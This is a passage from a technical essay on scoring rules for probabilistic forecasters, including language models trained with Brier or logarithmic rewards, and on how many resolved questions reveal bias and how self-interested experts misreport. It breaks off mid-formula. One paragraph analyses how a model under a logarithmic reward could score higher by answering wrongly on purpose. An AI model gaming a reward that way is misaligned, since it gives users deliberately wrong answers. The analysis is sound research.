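The optimization error is the amount by which the penalized loss still exceeds its minimum. If λ and the optimization error are both 0.0005, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.032.

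The guarantee is much weaker for new cases. In the setting that Fujisawa and Futami work out most fully, the limit gains an extra term of at least 12/√n for n training examples. This term is at least 0.12 with 10,000 examples, and reducing it to 0.01 takes at least 1.44 million. These are worst-case guarantees, so real models may do much better.

The proof also assumes that any gradual adjustment of an allowed forecaster is another allowed forecaster. Fujisawa and Futami studied kernel methods, which base each prediction on its similarity to the training examples. The assumption holds for one common type, the Laplace kernel, when the input is a single number, which includes the case of a developer correcting another model's reports. It fails for inputs with more than one number and for the popular Gaussian kernel, though a weaker guarantee still holds in those cases. None of these theorems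 covers a large language model.

### Disagreement between separately trained copies

Adjustments can't reveal that a model has ignored evidence, but a second copy of the model sometimes can. Suppose a developer trains several copies that differ only in their random starting points and the order of their training data. On any question, a copy's expected squared error is

(error of the average report)² + variance of the reports between copies.

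The developer can measure the variance without knowing the correct probabilities, because it equals half the average squared difference between two copies' reports. If two copies typically differ by 6 percentage points, the variance is 0.06²/2 = 0.0018. Each copy then has an expected excess Brier loss of at least 0.0018 and a typical error of at least 4.2 percentage points.

This method misses every error that the copies share. If the training data contains few articles about a certain country, all of the copies may report 20% when the correct probability is 50%, and the measured variance will be zero. Copies trained on the same data with the same rule will probably share many such errors, including any tendency to report too high or too low.

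A developer who can do only one training run can compare several answers from the same model. Beyond Binary Rewards reports that training with the Brier score made a language model's stated confidence vary less when different lines of reasoning led to the same answer. This consistency reduces one source of error, but it doesn't show that the stated confidence is correct.

### Extrapolating the loss

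Another approach is to train models of increasing size and estimate where their losses are heading. The developer fits a curve such as

loss = E + A × N^(−a),

where N is the amount of computation and E, A and a are constants. E is the estimated floor, and the rest of the loss is the estimated excess.

Suppose two successive tenfold increases in computation lower the loss from 2.20 to 2.10 and then to 2.05 nats. The second improvement is half the first, and if the improvements keep halving, they will add up to another 0.05. The floor is then 2.00, and the largest model has an excess loss of 0.05. If the last measurement had been 2.04 instead, each improvement would be 60% of the one before, and the floor would be 1.95. The excess would then be 0.09, so a difference of 0.01 in one measurement nearly doubles the estimated excess.

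Even an accurate curve gives only the loss that this family of models would approach with unlimited computation. If all the models lack some useful method or information, the true minimum is lower. A new training method can also change the curve, as OpenAI's recent results show.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Pachocki published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss and proposed it as a measure for comparing developers' progress. Pretraining is the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. The measure, called log-perplexity, is the average loss per token under the logarithmic rule (Raschka, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, 2026). Perplexity is the exponential of that average. Chakraborty and colleagues prefer log-perplexity because exponentiation slightly rewards exaggerating high probabilities when the test is small.

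OpenAI tested its models on code it had kept out of their training data. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 nats per token, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics about 0.76. GPT-3.5 therefore gave the correct next token a typical probability of 37%, and the last model gave it 47%.

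The evaluation organization METR analyzed pretraining loss figures for 13 models. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 nats a year since then, 7.1 times as fast. At the new pace, it falls by 0.001 nats every two or three days.

Since the test data stayed the same, the whole decline was in excess loss, so GPT-3.5 must have had an excess of at least 0.23 nats per token. But we can't tell from the record how much excess the newest models have, because nobody knows the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's code. The model at 0.76 has an excess of 0.06 nats per token if that minimum is 0.70, and 0.46 if it is 0.30. Extrapolating the minimum from the slow progress before 2026 would have been risky, because the fitted curve could easily have put it above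 the losses OpenAI has reached since progress accelerated.

The measurements are also in doubt. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) is concerned that the figures may not correct for the new way of dividing text into tokens introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokens were 10% longer on average, a model that predicted the text equally well would have a 10% higher loss per token. Mowshowitz also reports that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement, and that OpenAI acknowledges having little held-out data. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the acceleration, but considers it possible.

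For a forecaster, the measure's most important limitation is that it covers only pretraining. Kaplan (2026) published a similar record for Anthropic's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and pointed out that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Developers usually train a model to state probabilities about events during that later stage, so two models with the same pretraining loss could have very different excess losses as forecasters.

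### How the rule acts through training

Where the excess loss remains depends partly on the scoring rule, because the rule determines how strongly each error changes the model. Many models calculate a number z, the log-odds, and convert it into a report with the logistic function q = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A small increase in z raises the report by q(1 − q) times as much. The expected loss rises with the report at the rate G″(q)(q − p), as the earlier calculation of the misreport cost showed. Multiplying the two rates gives the average gradient, which is the rate at which the expected loss changes with z:

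average gradient = G″(q) × q(1 − q) × (q − p).

Gradient descent changes z in proportion to this quantity. Under the logarithmic rule, the curvature 1/(q(1 − q)) cancels the middle factor, so the gradient equals the error, q − p. The table shows the gradient per unit of error under each rule in its usual form.

| Report | Logarithmic | Quadratic | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
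| 10% | 1 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 1% | 1 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

At a report of 1%, the quadratic rule corrects an error about 2% as strongly as the logarithmic rule does, and the spherical rule about 1% as strongly. This matters most when a model is confidently wrong. If a model reports 1% for an event whose correct probability is 50%, the quadratic rule needs about 13 times as many steps as the logarithmic rule to raise the report to 25%, given the same small step size.

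A developer could compensate by increasing the step size, but one model answers many kinds of questions. Steps 50 times as large would make the quadratic rule about as strong as the logarithmic rule at a report of 1%, but 25 times as strong at a report of 50%, where the model might overshoot. With ordinary steps, the quadratic rule mostly improves reports near 50%, and errors on rare events last longer. These errors also add little to the average Brier loss, so the developer may stop training before the model has corrected them.

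The formula changes when a language model writes its probability as text and learns by reinforcement learning. If the probability of each sampled report grows in proportion to its advantage in score, the average report moves by approximately

step size × variance of the sampled reports × G″(q)(p − q).

The variance of the model's reports takes the place of q(1 − q). If the model gives the same wrong number every time, the variance is zero and it learns nothing from its scores, whichever scoring rule the developer uses. A model that has become very consistent may therefore stop improving before its reports are correct.

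### Noise and step size

Outcomes are random, so even a model with the right report keeps receiving small pushes away from it. Consider a model that has only one adjustable number, z, and answers only one kind of question, with a correct probability of p. Under the logarithmic rule, each outcome changes z by the step size s times y − q. On average, a step shrinks any existing error in z by a fraction s × p(1 − p), and it adds noise with a variance of s² × p(1 − p). The two effects balance when z has a variance of s/2, which gives

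typical error of the report = p(1 − p) × √(s/2).

When the event has an even chance of happening and the step size is 0.01, the report keeps fluctuating around 50% with a typical error of 1.8 percentage points, however long training continues. The average excess loss is about 0.0006 nats. Cutting the step size to 0.0001 reduces the typical error to 0.18 points, but the model takes about 40,000 steps instead of 400 to remove roughly two-thirds of an initial error. Developers usually start with large steps and shrink them during training, which gives them most of the speed of large steps and most of the accuracy of small ones.

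Errors in the reported probabilities of rare events take longer to correct. If the correct probability is 1% and the step size is 0.01, removing two-thirds of a small error takes about 10,000 steps under the logarithmic rule and 510,000 under the quadratic rule. A training run long enough for common events may therefore end while the reports on rare ones are still close to where they started.

Limited data leaves some excess loss even if the optimization is perfect. With 1,000 past outcomes, the best-fitting report is the observed frequency, which is typically off by 1.6 percentage points when the correct probability is 50%. Under the logarithmic rule, the average excess loss is about 1/(2n), or 0.0005 nats, for almost any correct probability. A large model that has to learn many such probabilities from the same data will have a larger excess loss, unless learning from one kind of question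 also helps with others.

### Language models trained with the Brier score

Beyond Binary Rewards tested how much a scoring rule improves a language model's reports. It trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, to answer questions and state its confidence in each answer. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of the stated confidence.

With the two rewards combined, the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. If an answer has probability p of being correct and the model reports p truthfully, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², which increases with p. An answer that is certainly wrong, reported with 0% confidence, incurs no Brier penalty but earns zero reward.

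With the logarithmic rule, a model can get a higher expected reward by answering wrongly on purpose. An answer with an even chance of being correct has an expected reward of 0.50 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence earns zero. The model would do better to answer wrongly whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being correct. Giving more weight to correctness would prevent this for some questions, but no fixed weight works for all of them, because the logarithmic penalty has no limit.

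The researchers trained the model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset in which each answer requires facts from two paragraphs. They removed none, one or both of these paragraphs so that the model had good reason to be more confident on some questions than on others. For comparison, they trained a second model only for correctness, and trained separate classifiers to predict whether its answers were right, using either logarithmic loss or squared error. They tested all of them on HotpotQA and six other datasets. The calibration error in the table is the average difference between stated confidence and accuracy, after sorting the answers into ten bins by confidence.

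| Training | Brier loss, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Brier loss, other datasets | Calibration error, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Correctness, plus logarithmic classifier | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Correctness, plus squared-error classifier | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
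| Correctness and Brier score together | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Adding the Brier score barely changed accuracy on HotpotQA, which was 62.1% compared with 63.0% for the model trained only for correctness. In a similar experiment with mathematics problems, adding the score reduced calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10.

The calibration error of 0.03 on HotpotQA is impressive, but it isn't an estimate of the typical error. A model with the same accuracy that reported 62% for every answer would have a calibration error of zero and a Brier loss of 0.235, only slightly worse than the trained model's 0.21. Most of the remaining loss is refinement, and the experiment doesn't show how much of it a better forecaster could remove.

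One result suggests that some of it was removable. The researchers measured how often a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. This happened 69% of the time for the confidence stated by the Brier-trained model. It happened 72% of the time for the average probability that the model trained only for correctness gave to the words of its answer, even though this probability was far too high overall. The comparison is only suggestive because the figures come from different models, but it is what one would expect if a language model's internal probabilities contained information that its stated confidence left out.

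The two classifiers differ only in their training loss, so they allow a direct comparison of the rules. On HotpotQA they had the same Brier loss, and their calibration errors differed by 0.02. On the other datasets, the logarithmic classifier was better calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.24 compared with 0.33. This fits the idea that the logarithmic rule corrects confident mistakes more strongly. However, one pair of classifiers is little evidence, and Turtel and colleagues found almost no difference between their Brier-trained and log-trained forecasters.

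Unfamiliar questions made a larger difference than the choice of rule. The Brier-trained model's calibration error rose from 0.03 on HotpotQA to 0.21 on the other datasets. An average error of 0.21 accounts for at least 0.21² = 0.044 of the Brier loss, about a fifth of the total. A developer with enough resolved questions from each dataset could remove that part of the loss just by adjusting the reports.

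## How many resolved questions reveal a small bias

The number of resolved questions a developer needs depends on how small an error they want to find. Suppose two forecasters answer the same n questions, each about an event with probability p. A reference forecaster reports p, and a biased one reports p + d. On each question, the reference forecaster's score minus the biased forecaster's has an expected value of about G″(p)d²/2, which is the expected score lost by misreporting.

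Luck makes the actual differences vary. Under any proper rule, a forecaster who reports q scores G′(q) more if the event happens than if it doesn't. The outcome therefore shifts the difference between the two forecasters' scores by about G″(p)d, and the standard deviation of the difference is about

G″(p)d × √(p(1 − p)).

Under the quadratic rule, a bias of one percentage point on a question with a 50% chance of resolving yes worsens the score by 0.0001 on average, while the standard deviation of that change on a single question is 0.01, 100 times as large. Under the logarithmic rule, both figures are twice as large.

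Averaging over n independent questions leaves the expected difference unchanged but divides the standard deviation by √n, which gives the standard error. Measured in standard errors, the expected difference is

(d/2) × √(n/(p(1 − p))).

The curvature cancels because a rule with more curvature increases the expected penalty for a small bias and the effect of luck by the same factor. If all the questions have the same probability, no proper rule reveals a small bias in fewer questions than another.

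Statisticians usually call a difference significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which happens by luck in only 5% of comparisons between equally good forecasters. For the expected difference to be that large, the developer needs

n = 4 × 1.96² × p(1 − p)/d².

For events with an even chance, this is about 38,400 questions for a one-point bias and 1,540 for a five-point bias. With that many questions, the test finds the bias about half the time, because the actual difference is smaller than expected as often as it is larger. Finding the bias 80% of the time takes about twice as many questions.

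A bias that is small relative to the probability is even harder to detect when the event is rare. Reporting 1.1% for events with a 1% chance exaggerates the risk by a tenth, and detecting this takes about 152,000 questions by the formula. Reporting 55% for events with a 50% chance exaggerates by the same proportion but is easier to detect.

### Why a direct test needs fewer questions

A developer can also compare the average outcome with the average report instead of using scores. The expected gap is d, and its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), so the gap reaches 1.96 standard errors with a quarter as many questions as the score comparison needs.

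| Bias at an even chance | Score comparison | Score comparison, found 80% of the time | Direct test | Direct test, found 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 38,400 | 78,500 | 9,600 | 19,600 |
| 2 points | 9,600 | 19,600 | 2,400 | 4,900 |
| 5 points | 1,540 | 3,140 | 384 | 785 |
| 10 points | 384 | 785 | 96 | 196 |

The reason is easiest to see with the quadratic rule, where the score difference on a question is

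(y − p − d)² − (y − p)² = −2d × (y − p − d/2).

Averaged over many questions, this difference is positive if the frequency of the event falls below p + d/2, the midpoint between the two reports, so its sign shows only which report is closer to the frequency. The correct probability is d/2 from that midpoint but d from the biased report. Halving the distance quadruples the number of questions needed, so comparing scores takes four times as many questions as the direct test. The developer could get the direct test's result from the scores by comparing the total difference with the total expected if the biased report were correct, instead of with zero.

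Other proper rules put the dividing line between the two reports in a slightly different place, which matters when the reports are far apart. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with 10,000 map regions. One forecast gives each region a 0.1% chance of an earthquake, and the other gives it a third of that. The dividing line is at 6.7 earthquakes under the quadratic rule and 6.1 under the logarithmic rule. To prefer the higher forecast with 95% confidence, a seismologist would need to observe at least 13 earthquakes under the quadratic rule or 12 under the logarithmic rule. If the higher forecast is correct, the chance of observing that many is only 21% for the quadratic rule and 30% for the logarithmic rule, so even 10,000 outcomes usually won't reveal that a forecast is too low by a factor of three.

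### What benchmarks can detect

MacKay describes the same problem in terms of luck and skill. A forecaster who is off by 10 percentage points on every even-chance question has a 16% chance of beating a perfect forecaster over 100 questions, and a 2% chance over 400. MacKay won the University of York mathematics department's 2010 World Cup forecasting tournament by 0.002 points per match, ahead of a colleague who had copied the bookmakers' odds. MacKay concludes that the win was probably luck.

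He also gives a limit that doesn't require knowing the correct probabilities. If two forecasters' reports typically differ by δ, the standard error of the gap between their average Brier scores is at most δ/√n. In the experiment by Turtel and colleagues, the average Brier scores of the Brier-trained and log-trained models differed by 0.0005 on 965 questions. If the models' reports typically differed by 5 percentage points, the standard error could be as high as 0.0016, about three times the gap.

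Many tests of AI forecasters are smaller than that. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) used 202 questions from a Metaculus tournament to study whether language models forecast better after seeing each other's answers. Across its four comparisons, the smallest difference it could detect 80% of the time ranged from 0.023 to 0.061 nats. An otherwise perfect forecaster would lose an average of 0.023 nats on even-chance questions by being off by 11 percentage points on each one.

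*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) calculates how many questions its benchmark needs to show that a model forecasts better than a prediction market. If the model's reports typically differ from the market price by 15 points, an advantage of 0.02 in Brier score takes about 350 questions to detect, and an advantage of 0.005 takes about 5,570. In the paper's simulation of 350 questions, three artificial forecasters that based their reports on the true probabilities beat the market by 0.003 to 0.005, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

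Such calculations are still unusual. According to *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish* (2026), which covers models that predict time series, no forecasting leaderboard gives the smallest difference its data can detect.

### Where the rule matters again

The curvature cancels only if all the questions have the same probability. If the probabilities differ, each question's contribution to the total is proportional to the curvature at its probability, so the scoring rule determines how much weight each question gets.

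Suppose half the events have a 50% chance and half have a 10% chance, and the biased forecaster overstates every probability by one point. For the expected difference to reach 1.96 standard errors, the developer needs about 21,000 questions with the logarithmic rule, 26,000 with the quadratic rule and 38,000 with the spherical rule. Outcomes at 10% are less variable than outcomes at 50%, so each is better evidence about a one-point bias. The best weights are inversely proportional to the variance p(1 − p), and the logarithmic rule applies these weights because its curvature is 1/(p(1 − p)).

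This advantage follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933. The lemma is about the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that one forecaster gave to the whole record of outcomes divided by the probability that the other gave. The logarithm of this ratio is the sum of the differences between their logarithmic scores. If one forecaster is exactly right, no test with the same rate of false alarms is more likely than the likelihood ratio test to detect that the other forecaster is wrong.

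Researchers often use the Diebold–Mariano test, which divides the average score difference by its estimated standard error. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) points out that with logarithmic scores, this test has the same form as the likelihood-ratio test, except that its threshold is estimated from the data. Its false-alarm rate can therefore differ from the intended rate, and *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022) notes that the Neyman–Pearson lemma applies only when the two rates are equal.

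The lemma also doesn't apply when both forecasters are wrong, as real forecasters nearly always are. In one simulation in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, neither of two forecasts matched the process that generated the data, but one was closer. With 100 observations, a score built from the quadratic rule identified the closer forecast more often than the logarithmic score did.

When two forecasters are good at different things, the weight a scoring rule gives to errors at different probabilities can decide which one scores better. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a hypothetical test with 50 even-chance questions and 50 about events that happen 5% of the time. One forecaster predicts the rare events perfectly but reports 50% on the other questions, for an average Brier loss of 0.125. Another knows only the base rate for the rare events but lowers the loss on the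 even-chance questions from 0.25 to 0.15, for an average of about 0.10. If the second forecaster's reports are calibrated, the two would have nearly equal average losses under the logarithmic rule, at 0.35 and 0.34 nats.

### When more questions don't help

The score comparison requires a reference forecaster who knows the correct probabilities, and no such forecaster exists for real events. Developers can use a market price or another model instead, but its errors then affect the result. If the correct probability is 50%, a model's forecast of 52% and a market price of 48% have the same expected loss, so comparing their scores would never reveal the model's bias, however many questions were resolved. The comparison also misses any bias that the model and the reference share. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.87 between the biases of three language models and those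 of human forecasters from before ChatGPT, across five categories of question.

Outcomes can also depend on each other. A recession affects hundreds of economic questions at once, and earthquakes cluster in space and time. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of ρ, then n questions provide only as much information about an average bias as

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.01, this number can never exceed 100. At an even chance, the average outcome would then have a standard error of at least 5 points, and even the direct test could not reliably find a one-point bias. Serafini and colleagues suggest using a version of the Diebold–Mariano test that allows for correlation. This makes the standard error more honest, but it can't replace the missing information.

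The direct test has its own weakness, because opposite errors cancel. Suppose a model overstates one party's chances by 5 points and understates the other's by 5 points, on equal numbers of even-chance questions. The average outcome will match the average report. A developer who thinks to test the parties separately can find the bias with about 384 questions on each. Checking 100 possible features requires a stricter threshold to avoid false alarms, which raises the number to about 1,210 questions on each side of the relevant feature. The bias could also follow a feature that nobody checks. A comparison with a perfect reference forecaster would find the bias without this search, because squared errors don't cancel.

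Finally, the kind of question that matters most may come up rarely. *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades* (Grimmer, Knox and Westwood, 2024) argues that US presidential elections are too rare to show which forecasters are good. If each party had an even chance in every election, finding a 10-point bias toward one party with the direct test would take 96 elections, or 384 years. Results from individual states add data, but a national swing moves many of them together.

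### Rounding 888,328 forecasts

Forecasting tournaments on world politics show how visible small errors are in practice. The US intelligence research agency IARPA ran these tournaments between 2011 and 2015, with questions such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a certain date. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) analyzed 888,328 forecasts on 380 yes-or-no questions from 1,832 participants in one team, the Good Judgment Project.

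Friedman and colleagues tested whether analysts lose accuracy by using vague words instead of numbers. They divided the scale from 0% to 100% into equal bins, moved every forecast to the middle of its bin, and calculated how much the Brier loss rose. Two bins correspond to phrases such as "we judge", which convey only that something is likely. Three bins correspond to low, moderate and high confidence, and seven to a scale of words such as "very unlikely". Because forecasts on the same question share an outcome, the researchers averaged them by question and treated the data as 380 observations instead of 888,328.

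The table shows the average percentage increase in loss, with the median in parentheses. The superforecasters were the top 2% of participants each year.

| Forecasters | Brier loss before rounding | Seven bins | Three bins | Two bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.153 | 1.9% (1.2%) | 11.8% (7.3%) | 31.4% (22.1%) |
| Untrained individuals | 0.189 | 0.5% (0.2%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 15.0% (9.9%) |
| Trained groups | 0.136 | 3.3% (2.4%) | 17.8% (11.0%) | 48.6% (30.1%) |
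| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 40.4% (10.2%) | 236.1% (54.7%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |

The superforecasters' percentages are so high partly because their losses were often tiny before rounding. Someone who reports 2% for an event that doesn't happen has a loss of 0.0004. Rounding the report to 7%, the middle of the lowest of seven bins, raises the loss to 0.005, about 13 times as much.

Rounding into seven bins moves a typical report by about 4 points. Across all forecasters, the average increase of 1.9% was not statistically significant, but the median increase was. This is roughly consistent with the earlier formula, under which detecting 4-point errors takes about 2,400 even-chance questions.

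Rounding can improve forecasts. For reports below 14% or above 86%, moving to the middle of the bin reduced the median Brier loss of all forecasters by 0.5%, although it raised the average by 3.4%. Under the logarithmic rule, both the median and the average fell. Many of these forecasters were probably overconfident, so rounding moved their reports closer to the correct probabilities. A small misreport adds only its square to the expected Brier loss if the forecaster starts from the correct probability. If a report is already 5 points too high, raising it by another point adds 0.0011 to the expected loss, 11 times as much as a one-point move from the correct probability, and lowering it by a point reduces the loss by 0.0009.

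Friedman and colleagues also looked for the coarsest scale that did not measurably harm each person's forecasts. For superforecasters, this scale had 11.3 bins on average. Rounding to such a scale moves a typical report by about 2.6 points, so changes of that size were too small to detect, though not necessarily harmless. The scale was finer for people who had answered more questions, but Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of this came from experience and how much from having more data.

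These thresholds are harder to interpret because they are based on the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. Chakraborty and colleagues also suggest this test for comparing models, but note that it concerns the median instead of the mean. Suppose a forecaster reports 2% for events with a 7% chance. Rounding those reports to 7% improves the expected score but worsens the actual score 93% of the time, so a test of medians can classify the rounding as harmful.

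*Precision of Sets of Forecasts* measures precision by how much a set of forecasts can be perturbed before its score becomes significantly worse. If the perturbations are random and the original forecasts are correct, this amount is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so the same forecaster would appear twice as precise with four times as many questions.

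## What a forecaster with a stake in the result would report

Suppose a client pays an analyst $1,000 per point of score under the quadratic rule, and the analyst's manager, who likes high forecasts, adds a bonus of $1 for every percentage point of the reported probability. If the analyst believes that an event is 70% likely, reporting 71% adds $1 to the bonus and lowers the expected pay for accuracy by 10 cents. The analyst's expected total pay is highest at a report of 75%, which adds $5 to the bonus and lowers the expected pay for accuracy by $2.50. Above 75%, each additional percentage point costs more than the $1 it earns.

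The same calculation works for any smooth rule. Let b be the benefit per unit of report, measured in points of score. A misreport of size d brings a benefit of bd and costs about G″(p)d²/2, so the forecaster's net gain is

bd − G″(p)d²/2.

This is largest when

d = b/G″(p).

The benefit is then b²/G″(p), and the forecaster loses half that amount in expected score. In the example, the bonus is worth $100 for a full unit of probability, so b = 0.1. The curvature is 2, so the forecaster shifts the report by 0.05, gains a benefit of 0.005 and loses 0.0025 in expected score.

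However small b is, the best report differs from the belief, because the forecaster always gains more from a small enough misreport than they lose in expected score. The table shows the best report under each rule in its usual form when b = 0.1. The figures come from the exact condition (q − p)G″(q) = b.

| Belief | Logarithmic | Quadratic | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52.5% | 55.0% | 53.6% |
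| 10% | 11.0% | 15.0% | 16.2% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 6.0% | 8.7% |

Paying more for accuracy reduces the bonus's effect on the report faster than it reduces slack. If the client paid $10,000 per point and the bonus stayed the same, the analyst would overstate the probability by half a percentage point instead of 5. Narrowing the slack by the same factor of 10 would take 100 times the pay.

### Tipping a decision

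Often the forecaster's stake is in a decision that depends on the reported number. Suppose a company will launch a product if the reported chance of high demand is at least 50%, and the forecaster, who wants the launch, believes the chance is 48%. Under the quadratic rule, reporting 50% lowers the expected score by 0.02² = 0.0004, which is 40 cents if the forecaster is paid $1,000 per point. The forecaster therefore gains by reporting 50% if the launch is worth more than that to them.

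A forecaster with a larger benefit B from the launch would report 50% whenever their belief is below that threshold by no more than √B. If B is 0.01, this covers beliefs from 40% to 50%. Reports would cluster at exactly 50%, since a higher report would lower the expected score further without changing the decision.

The company can lose far more than the forecaster gains. If the launch earns $1 million when demand is high and loses $1 million when it is low, the company expects to lose $40,000 by launching at a true chance of 48%. The loss is limited only because the company is nearly indifferent near its threshold. If the forecaster's beliefs are evenly spread between 0% and 100%, a benefit worth 40 cents changes 2% of the decisions, at an average loss of $20,000 each.

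### Deducting the expert's interest

Boutilier (2012), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, studies this problem in detail. In the main example, a chief strategy officer asks the head of a division how likely a new product is to sell well, and the division head would gain influence in the company if the product were developed. Boutilier also mentions a member of a hiring committee who exaggerates the chance that a candidate will go elsewhere, so that the committee makes its offer to someone else.

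Boutilier's solution is a compensation rule that pays the expert a proper score minus the expert's benefit from the decision. Boutilier proved that every proper compensation rule has this form. Suppose the company pays $100,000 per point and approval is worth $1,000 to the division head. Moving the report from 48% to 50% would cost the division head $40 but win the $1,000 benefit. If the company deducts $1,000 whenever it approves a product, the gain disappears and the $40 loss remains. If the benefit also depends on the outcome, for instance because a failed product would embarrass the division head, the company deducts the benefit the division head actually received.

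The expert doesn't need to know the company's threshold in advance, only which decision it made. The deduction is still needed even if the company keeps the threshold secret. If the division head thinks the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 40% and 60%, each percentage point added to the reported probability in that range raises the perceived chance of approval by 5 points. With a benefit of 0.01, this gives b = 0.05, so the division head overstates the probability by 2.5 points.

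Deductions can make the job unattractive. An expert who expects the company to approve the product anyway may prefer to say nothing and keep the whole benefit. To guarantee that no expert has this reason to stay silent, the company may have to pay as much as the largest difference its decision could make to the expert. Boutilier therefore recommends asking experts whose interests are small or close to the company's own, or employees whom the company can require to forecast.

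### How far an expert would misreport

The company will rarely know the expert's interests exactly. Suppose it knows each decision's value to the expert only to within a range of width δ. It might deduct δ too little for the decision the expert prefers and δ too much for the other, so the expert could gain up to 2δ by flipping the decision. If the company always uses the same point in each range, such as the middle, the errors partly offset and the gain is at most δ.

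The misreport cost then limits how far the report can move. If the curvature is at least m everywhere, a misreport of size d costs at least md²/2. The expert will accept this cost only if the benefit covers it, so md²/2 ≤ 2δ, and therefore

|d| ≤ √(4δ/m).

If the company always uses the same point in each range, the limit is √(2δ/m). The 2011 working paper of the same title proves both results this way.

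Suppose the company in the example knows the value of each decision to within a range of $100, which equals 0.001 points. Under the quadratic rule, the division head's report is within 4.5 percentage points of their belief, or 3.2 if the company always uses the middle of the range. If a product would earn or lose $1 million, the misreport would cost the company at most about $89,000 in expected profit, or $63,000 if it uses the middle of the range.

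Boutilier also gives a stronger version, which assumes that a misreport lowers the expected score by at least m times its size, rather than m times its size squared. No proper rule can meet that condition at every probability, although a rule with a kink can meet it at a single threshold.

### Putting the curvature where decisions change

A misreport that doesn't change the decision doesn't harm the company. Boutilier therefore proposes concentrating the curvature near the thresholds, especially those where the wrong decision would be most expensive. If two versions of a product would earn similar profits, the threshold between them needs less curvature than the threshold between launching and abandoning the product.

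Comparing three rules with scores between 0 and 1 shows how much this helps. The first is the quadratic rule. The second has a curvature of 20 between 45% and 55% and none elsewhere, which uses up the total supply of 2. The third is the V-shaped rule with its kink at 50%, which gives one point if the report is on the correct side. The company must score a report of exactly 50% as a prediction of high demand, since that report triggers the launch. Otherwise the forecaster could report 50% without lowering their expected score.

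| Belief | Cost of reporting 50%, quadratic | Curvature between 45% and 55% | Kink at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | 0.0004 | 0.004 | 0.04 |
| 45% | 0.0025 | 0.025 | 0.10 |
| 40% | 0.01 | 0.075 | 0.20 |

A forecaster who gains 0.01 from a particular decision would report high enough to get it at any belief above 40% under the quadratic rule, above 46.8% under the concentrated rule and above 49.5% under the V-shaped rule. However, the concentrated rule gives a forecaster who believes 20% the same expected score for any report below 45%, so the company gets a reliable decision but loses most of the information in the forecast. The company also has to know its threshold when it designs the rule, and a rule designed for one client's threshold may not suit another's.

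Boutilier also considers a company that sometimes decides at random. Suppose the chance of a launch rises steadily from 0 to 100% as the report goes from 40% to 60%. A tiny misreport can then no longer flip the decision, and Boutilier suggests that with enough curvature the expert would report truthfully. By the earlier calculation, though, curvature alone makes the misreport smaller but doesn't eliminate it. With a benefit of 0.01 and the quadratic rule, a forecaster who believes 48% reports 50.5%, which raises the chance of a launch from 40% to 52.5%. This policy also requires the company to launch some products that it expects to fail.

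These designs all assume that the company eventually learns the outcome. *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (2023) gives the example of a new electric car that a manufacturer builds only if the forecast is good enough. An expert who wants to stop the project can report a low probability, and then nobody will find out how the car would have sold. Scoring the forecast against sales can't deter that misreport, however curved the scoring rule is.

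### Misreports that higher pay doesn't prevent

A forecaster can have a reason to misreport even without a stake in the result. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) considers forecasters who value money less the later they receive it. Suppose a question asks whether a company will go bankrupt within two years. The forecaster is paid early if the company goes bankrupt, but only at the deadline if it survives. If the forecaster values money paid at the deadline at 90% of the same amount paid early, bankruptcy has a weight of 1 in the expected score and survival has a weight of 0.9. A forecaster who believes bankruptcy is 50% likely then does best by reporting 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9), or 52.6%. Paying ten times as much doesn't change this report, because it multiplies both payments by ten.

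The same is true when the forecast affects the outcome. A published forecast of a bank failure can cause depositors to withdraw their money, and a forecast of heavy traffic can lead drivers to take another route. Researchers call such forecasts performative. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), the word comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance does something by being said.

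With a performative forecast, the probability depends on the report, so we can write it as f(q). A report is accurate if f(q) = q, meaning that the event has the stated probability after people have read the forecast. Mathematicians call such a report a fixed point. The forecaster's expected score is

G(f(q)) − C(f(q), q),

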